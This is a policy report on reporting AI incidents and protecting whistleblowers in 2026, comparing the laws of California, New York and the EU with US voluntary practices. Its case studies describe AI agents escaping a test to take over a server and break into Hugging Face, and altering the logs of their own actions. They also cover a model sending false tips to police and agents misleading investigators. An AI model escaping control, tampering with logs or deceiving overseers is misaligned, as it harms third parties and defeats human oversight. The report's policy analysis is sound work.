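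The directive also encourages national authorities to submit near misses of particular technical interest. Europe therefore has a way to record an event like the stuck valve, but only if the authority hears about it and chooses to submit it. At least a public body makes that choice, rather than the plant's owner.

Anyone can search the public version of eMARS, which leaves out the names of companies and sites. Engineers at a refinery in Spain can still learn how a tank failed in Poland. Because reports can take up to a year, the database is a poor way to warn of urgent danger, so a comparable AI system would also need a faster private alert. It could also borrow the idea of a reporting threshold that doesn't depend on harm, such as any access by an agent to a system that its operator had closed to it.

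## Reports by employees and outside researchers

Even if the reporting threshold does not require harm, somebody still has to decide to report an incident. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier agents cause 100 control incidents in a year, and that developers notice 70 and report 50. Staff at the developers know about the 20 that their companies noticed but did not report. The other 30 will come to light only if a customer, a victim or an outside researcher notices them. A channel that accepts reports only from companies would miss half of the incidents.

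The hijacking of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents shows how outside research can prompt questions about a company's disclosure. Senator Blumenthal wrote in a letter of 9 September 2026 that researchers looking into the case suggested OpenAI had known about the hijacking by June and had cut off the agents' access (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked why the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason, but without the researchers' work the senator might not have known to ask.

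Investigators often can't get the evidence just by asking the company. Representative Casar's office (2026) released a follow-up letter telling OpenAI that its reply to his August questions was insufficient because it omitted the logs he had requested. An employee could at least tell an investigator which logs exist and where the company keeps them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the breach. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, its structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

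OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), it later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its information policies. On 9 October it said an internal investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

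OpenAI also released an internal memo, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes. In it, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni made those recommendations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October. They asked the company to honour its promise to embed outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They said they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the norms of the time.

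They also described the events behind the dismissals. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared unlabeled in her inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

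#### The dispute over METR

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the inquiry while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

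OpenAI has not publicly confirmed either conversation. Forlini notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

The two accounts may overlap. Someone could share a document protected by a written policy while doing what colleagues had always considered part of the job. OpenAI had good reason to control details of unfixed security flaws, and Korbak had good reason to talk candidly with investigators the company had invited.

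Outsiders do not have enough information to judge between them. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke, or what its investigation found beyond the matters in the letter. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They also mention a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never put to them.

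The dismissals can discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is correct, because remaining staff do not know what the three did wrong and so cannot tell what is safe to do. Publishing the relevant rules, without the personal details, would make this clearer. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and The News International reported that the company was finalising contracts with them.

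OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company told him it had fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a separate memo about security.

VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprints an open letter that current and former employees of frontier developers published in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline". Reports to that hotline still went to the company.

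### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI employees since January 2026. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which the act defines narrowly. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who comes across a fault while doing other work may not either.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The law protects reports to the state attorney general,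 federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting route. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and give their officers and directors a summary at least every quarter. These requirements make a report harder to suppress than one sent to an ordinary hotline, though the company still runs the investigation. California's wider whistleblower law also covers other employees, but they must reasonably believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation.

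The European Union's protection reaches more people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it anonymously, and officials can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which solves one of the main problems with anonymous reports. But the directive works through member states' employment laws, so it would probably do little for someone a developer dismissed in San Francisco.

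A bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. It was still a bill in early August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images shared without consent.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the federal bill but want Congress to strengthen it. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and let them report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to punish protected reports. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill does not mention company shares, which can make up much of an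 AI researcher's pay, or threats to a worker's visa.

#### A near miss that broke no law

Suppose a safety researcher had told the authorities in July 2026 that agents under test had taken control of an OpenAI server. Suppose also that nobody outside the company had been harmed and that OpenAI had broken no law.

In California, the researcher would have needed reasonable cause to connect the takeover with a catastrophe. Loss of control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but OpenAI could have replied that the agents were cheating on a test and not close to injuring 50 people. The researcher might have won that argument, but few people would risk their job on it. Reporting the storage agent's failed deletion of 1 March would have been even riskier, because lost delivery orders are much harder to link to a disaster of that size.

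European law protects only reports of a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the researcher could have argued that the takeover revealed a failure to do so. European law would still not protect a report of a near miss at a developer that had taken every required precaution.

The federal bill comes closest to covering the case because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when the danger breaks no law. But it does so only if the employer has failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, that the bill does not define it, and that companies could point to any response, however superficial. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. A researcher who reported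 the takeover that afternoon would have struggled to show that this response was inadequate. Yet the company restarted its tests two days later, and the agents soon got out again.

| | California | European Union | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees, former employees and independent contractors |
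| What they may report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's frontier AI act | Actual or suspected breaches of EU law | Breaches of federal law, or a serious danger that the employer has not handled appropriately |
| A near miss that broke no law | Only if it points to a catastrophe | Only if there is reason to suspect a breach | Only if the danger is serious and the response was inadequate |

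A better rule would list events staff may always report, such as an agent gaining access its operator had denied. They would then need to show only that they reasonably believed the event had happened.

These laws also don't protect an employee who tells METR about a danger, because METR is not an authority. They may not protect METR's own staff either. Gitau and colleagues point out that an evaluator who finds a developer misreporting test results doesn't work for the developer, and often doesn't work for one of its paid contractors. They propose extending the federal bill to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

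A narrow definition can exclude many people. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision later complained that the Labor Department had read the law too narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010.

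### Reports from researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the company's terms of service may forbid the experiments most likely to reveal a serious fault. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI lags far behind software security in handling reports of such faults. Software companies have long accepted reports from outsiders, as JFrog did when OpenAI told it about the flaw in JFrog's server.

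Suppose an outside researcher finds that a hidden instruction in an email can make the storage agent delete files. Longpre and colleagues would have the researcher fill in a standard flaw report giving the system's version, the steps that reproduce the fault, and its likely severity and victims. The developer could then repeat the test without a long exchange of messages. A customer with less technical knowledge could describe the damage and leave someone else to reproduce the fault.

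The developer would also offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow published rules, such as leaving other customers' data alone. Without that promise, a researcher who has broken the terms of service may be safest keeping quiet about the flaw.

The paper also calls for a central body to pass reports to everyone affected by the problems they describe. Four companies might sell agents built on the same model, and some methods of defeating safeguards work on models from several developers. If a researcher tells only one of the four companies, the other three remain exposed, but publishing the method immediately may help attackers. The central body could warn all four privately and set a date for publication.

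The safe harbour has advanced furthest. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. Evaluators must protect user data and avoid endangering the public. Signatories generally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. Both apply only to companies that choose to take part.

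The other two proposals have progressed less. People who find a flaw can use forms from several organisations, but the major developers don't use a common form, and no single body distributes reports to all of them.

Outside researchers also cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer invites them. An unreleased model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a safe harbour for public testing would not have helped anyone find the problem before the attack. An outside recipient of reports has to rely on the developer's staff and invited evaluators for information about such models.

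### Open models and everyday agents

When the wholesaler uses an agent through a developer's service, the developer usually keeps records of what the agent did. Anyone can copy an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the wholesaler downloads an open model to run its agent, the developer may never learn that the agent exists.

Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October memo, in response to New York's new law on frontier models. They argue that reporting should cover everyone involved in supplying and running an AI system. They also object to using training compute to decide which systems to regulate, and would look instead at how independently an agent acts, which tools it controls and where people use it. An agent that can delete a hospital's files may need closer attention than a stronger model that only answers questions,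 even if the agent took less computing power to train.

Matias and Zhang point to a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which openly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Because this was research rather than an attack, it shows what such models can do but not how often people will use them that way. Matias and Zhang also report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for agents. About half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained settings, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

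A body that had to investigate every fault in all of these tools would have little time left for frontier developers. It could accept reports about any agent but investigate only those that involved serious danger or a weakness common to many products. Matias and Zhang want to make reporting less burdensome and require strong standards for disclosing conflicts of interest, because they think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They also want common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. Without them, two companies could describe the same failure so differently that nobody would connect their reports.

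The memo warns that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can give them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Researchers have no reliable way to prevent this, so reports from people who saw the effects of an agent's actions remain valuable even when the agent's own explanation is available.

### What public databases can show

Members of the public can already submit cases to the AI Incident Database and, in California, report to a state portal. Databases that draw on news reports are useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened and in how many settings. A hospital considering a storage agent could search for earlier cases of such agents deleting data, and an engineer could find a similar earlier failure at another company. These databases also keep a record of an incident after the company has removed its own statement or newspapers have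 stopped covering it.

AI incident reports are a poor guide to how often failures occur, as are pilots' reports to NASA. An incident may get 50 articles because it involves a famous company, and a rising total of reports may mean only that journalists are paying closer attention.

News reports also arrive late. A database of press coverage could not have included Anthropic's January break-in until September, when the company disclosed it. An independent channel could still use these databases to look for patterns, then ask developers for the logs that articles seldom contain.

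### False reports, secrets and grudges

Some reports from employees and outsiders will be wrong. The federal bill would protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they are mistaken. EU law requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. The recipient should check a report against logs and hear the developer's reply before naming anyone in public. Standard flaw reports make checking easier for released models because another tester can try the same steps.

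Leaked secrets are a more serious worry, since an employee might send customers' private data or a method for defeating safeguards. Sending such a report to a few cleared officials is much safer than giving it to a journalist, and the employee need only say at first what happened and which records would prove it. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure, but only if other routes have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Developers can help by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, as the three OpenAI researchers asked.

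Somebody who expects to lose their job might also file a report to gain protection. Under the federal bill, the company could still dismiss that person for other reasons. An employee would first have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company could then defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed them anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if a company punishes somebody within 90 days of a report, though the company could rebut the presumption. The presumption would cover a researcher who reported on 1 March and was dismissed on 20 May, 80 days later, but not if the dismissal came on 15 June.

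A report can be true even if the reporter has a grudge, so the recipient should investigate the alleged hazard separately from the employment dispute. Investigators may be able to determine from the agent's logs whether it opened a forbidden server. A judge or agency that can see both sides' evidence should decide the employment dispute. In the OpenAI case, such a body could have read the messages to METR alongside the company's policies and decided whether Korbak had violated those policies.

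## What California, New York, the European Union and the US government require

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report their most serious incidents to the state, and the European Union has a similar requirement. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US government wants reports on far more events than these laws cover, but reporting to it is voluntary.

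| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) | US government (October 2026 practices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Any organisation that trains or tests advanced agents |
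| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Much the same as California | Deaths, other serious harms and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Control incidents and control near-misses |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code sets at 2 to 15 days | None in law |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
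| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Modelled on California's | Officials must protect trade secrets | No rule specific to AI incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as California | No separate duty | Yes |
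| Internal use | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Unclear for a model not yet on the market | Yes |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (late November 2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. This is largely true even of companies with a legal duty to report, because the laws set high thresholds for reporting and the guidance with a low threshold is voluntary.

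### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would have nothing to report.
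2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Because such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the event would probably reach the news before the state received a report.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, but the act does not define loss of control.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

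Only the deception clause can apply to an event that has hurt nobody, and it is also the hardest to apply. An engineer who finds that an agent has hidden its actions must judge whether this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and two honest engineers could disagree. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides that the likelihood has not materially increased, the state may never learn of the incident.

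The bill was once broader. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions that the bill's supporters had made to opponents. They limited some categories of incident to events that cause harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. California considered wider reporting and outside checks a year before the Hugging Face breach, but gave them up to get the bill passed.

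The compute threshold narrows the law further, because developers may report incidents involving models below it but do not have to. The threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

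### From discovery to the annual report

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Because the 15 days start at discovery, the deadline doesn't limit how long an incident can go undetected.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If the storage agent were about to cut off a hospital's insulin but nobody had yet fallen ill, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

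Filers use California's reporting form to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly, and say whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The medical wholesaler could use the portal, but would struggle to explain why its lost orders met the legal definition without seeing the agent's logs. The office must review developers' reports but "may review" those from the public.

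The act exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. Officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. They have no duty to warn other developers.

From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report could be very short, but a low count would be weak evidence about safety in 2026 because the definition excludes most of the events that alarmed people that year. If it had reviewed only one or two incidents, the office would also struggle to describe them without revealing the developer.

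Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty is capped at $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

### New York's narrower second draft

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original reporting duty was much wider than California's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report within 72 hours any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted this way, so OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the breach fell outside the law.

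Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws' scope as largely identical.

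New York's incident reporting rules differ from California's mainly in speed. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, as in California. People harmed by an incident cannot sue under the act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so enforcement depends on the state.

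Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency depends on which events a developer must disclose, and New York's shorter deadline has no effect on events that don't qualify for reporting.

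### Europe's longer list of harms

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that risk at a tenth of California's compute threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
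- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a patient fell seriously ill because the storage agent had deleted insulin orders, the event would meet this definition. In California, the developer could argue that it had never lost control of the agent, which was trying to free up disk space as its user had asked.

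The code of practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A near miss alone does not trigger a report, but when an incident occurs, the developer should include related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the act's own duty applies to every developer it covers, including those that don't sign.

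The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. That is 1,500 times California's cap for a single violation, which gives a developer unsure whether to report an incident a much stronger reason to report it.

The European system is weaker once a report arrives. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, but an incident does not oblige it to do either.

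### Three events under the rules

The table applies these rules to the Hugging Face breach, the false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police, and an invented red-team result. In the invented case, testers find that an unreleased model can give expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer never releases it. The table applies New York's law as if it were already in force.

| Event | California | New York | European Union | October 2026 practices |
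|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Officials said no | Probably no | OpenAI notified the authorities | Yes |
| False police tip | No | No | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Red-team result | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report | Only if the model acted without instruction |

#### The Hugging Face breach

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act's wording strongly supports them. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply.

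That clause is harder to dismiss, because some agents altered the records of their own actions in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. OpenAI could reply that the alterations were small trials and did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Settling that argument would require the logs. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether the breach was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

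GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The notice alone does not establish that the breach met the AI Act's definition, since a company facing a large fine may report a doubtful case as a precaution. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to report if the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied. New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August.

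All of these dates fall after the breach ended. The agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's server, which injured nobody, was even further below California's threshold.

#### The false police tip

The model deceived the Philadelphia police, but SB 53's deception clause covers only deception of the developer. Nobody was hurt, so the other clauses do not apply either. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its training may not have used enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model. The EU's definition requires a serious harm or a breach of European law. The tip went to police in the US and a spam filter caught it, so it probably involved neither.

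Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later. If the tip had qualified, that would have been within California's 15-day deadline but six days past New York's 72-hour deadline. Telling the police would not have satisfied New York's law anyway, because the report has to go to the state. California's SB 53 has no general requirement to tell the victim, who may be the only person able to limit the damage.

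#### The red-team result

None of these laws treats a hazard, such as a dangerous capability found in a laboratory, as an incident. California may still learn of the capability because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If a developer uses a weapons-capable model internally, the finding could appear in one of these confidential summaries, which the developer writes. If the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Neither duty applies to a model that the developer does not use internally or release.

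The EU's code similarly calls for developers to report on a model's risks before they put it on the market. The federal practices would not cover the result because the testers asked for the dangerous help, so the model did nothing it was not told to do. A second developer training a similar model would therefore not learn of the result through any of these systems, although it might need the warning most.

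### What Washington asks for

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the police tip and its model's visa applications, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated".

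The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

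A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices for control incidents. The guidance asks developers to take several steps after an incident:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- find the root cause and write an after-action report
- strengthen controls before restarting the system

It also calls for tamper-resistant logs and sets up channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The step on restarting would have applied to OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July, but that step leaves the developer to judge whether its own controls are strong enough.

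None of this binds developers. The NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring them. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September is also nonbinding, although Trump called it "morally binding". The task force has some leverage because its leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies under existing law. But developers have no published definition of "immediately" or of which incidents the demand covers.

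In November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Newsroom America also lists recommendations on liability for cyberattacks among the task force's work that month. The 12-month limit was advice, so a developer would still need to know whether a particular agency had accepted it.

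On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). An audit is still a commissioned assessment when the developer hires the auditor, and the deadline is no more enforceable than the accord.

It is also unclear whether the government's own recipient of reports is independent. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence works on frontier AI and helped issue the October practices. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were informally reporting to an office of the White House. A developer that sends NIST a candid account of a near miss needs to know who else will read it, as pilots do when they report to NASA.

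### Proposals from GovAI, Carnegie and the House of Commons

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wrote its September brief in response to the summer's break-ins. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the United States and Europe. The right-hand column gives, for each recommendation, a case in which it could have mattered.

| Recommendation | A relevant case |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Agents took over an OpenAI server two weeks before the Hugging Face breach |
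| Include training, testing and internal use | An unreleased model powered most of the agents in the breach |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI's terms excluded its staff's decision to let the test continue |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face waited nine days to learn whose agents had broken in |
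| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators first received records of only about 30% of the agents' activity |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | A developer may fear that an early report will become evidence against it |
| Require repair plans, check the repairs and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents got out again a day after it resumed testing |

These recommendations depend on one another. If near misses had to be reported, officials would have learned of the server takeover, but they could have done little with the report unless somebody was required to respond to it. Investigators could demand the logs, but would learn less if the developer had already deleted them. Tracing AI agents is the least familiar recommendation, and it would help victims most directly.

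The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, is more supportive of SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies say. It calls the law a critical first step, but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must decide how to triage it.

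SB 53 requires officials to review reports but gives them no express power to enter a developer's offices or seize its logs, so their ability to verify the reports is currently limited. The field is also small. Among the report's contributors, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread scarce expertise, but an investigator would need strict rules on who may examine a former or future employer.

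In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in AI regulation, including mandatory incident reporting, statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, and controls on internal deployment. The committee, which published the report on 18 November, argues that recent incidents have damaged the trust on which wider use of AI depends. The committee is right to treat access and reporting as separate gaps, because an official who receives a report but cannot examine the model has only the developer's account of what happened.

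California may act first. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the catastrophic-risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The bill would also require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach. This requirement matters more than the lower threshold, which alone would not clearly have covered the breach because nobody was injured. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to make it stronger.

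### Objections to wider duties

#### Overload

A badly drafted near-miss rule could produce more reports than officials can handle. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 82,000 reports. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million. The models and tests differed, but AISI's broader definition of an event also accounts for much of the gap.

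Lawmakers can control the number of reports by choosing which events developers must report. Anthropic's wider search found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and requiring a report for each would be useless. A narrower rule, such as one covering only cases where an agent entered a system it was not allowed to access, would produce far fewer reports. Developers could also report each fault once, however many runs it affects. Anthropic's first three break-ins had the same cause and could have gone into one report.

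Smaller events could go to the recipient as quarterly counts instead of separate reports. But without money for analysts, a requirement to report near misses would mostly produce unanalyzed records, like the FAA's data on helicopters near Washington.

Independent investigations cost much more than reading reports, so GovAI would reserve them for serious cases. A board that investigated five cases a year thoroughly would be more useful than one that investigated 200 superficially.

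#### Liability

Hoefer points out that the most useful report also creates the most legal risk for its author, because it records what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish: what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. SB 53 keeps reports away from journalists but does not bar their use in court.

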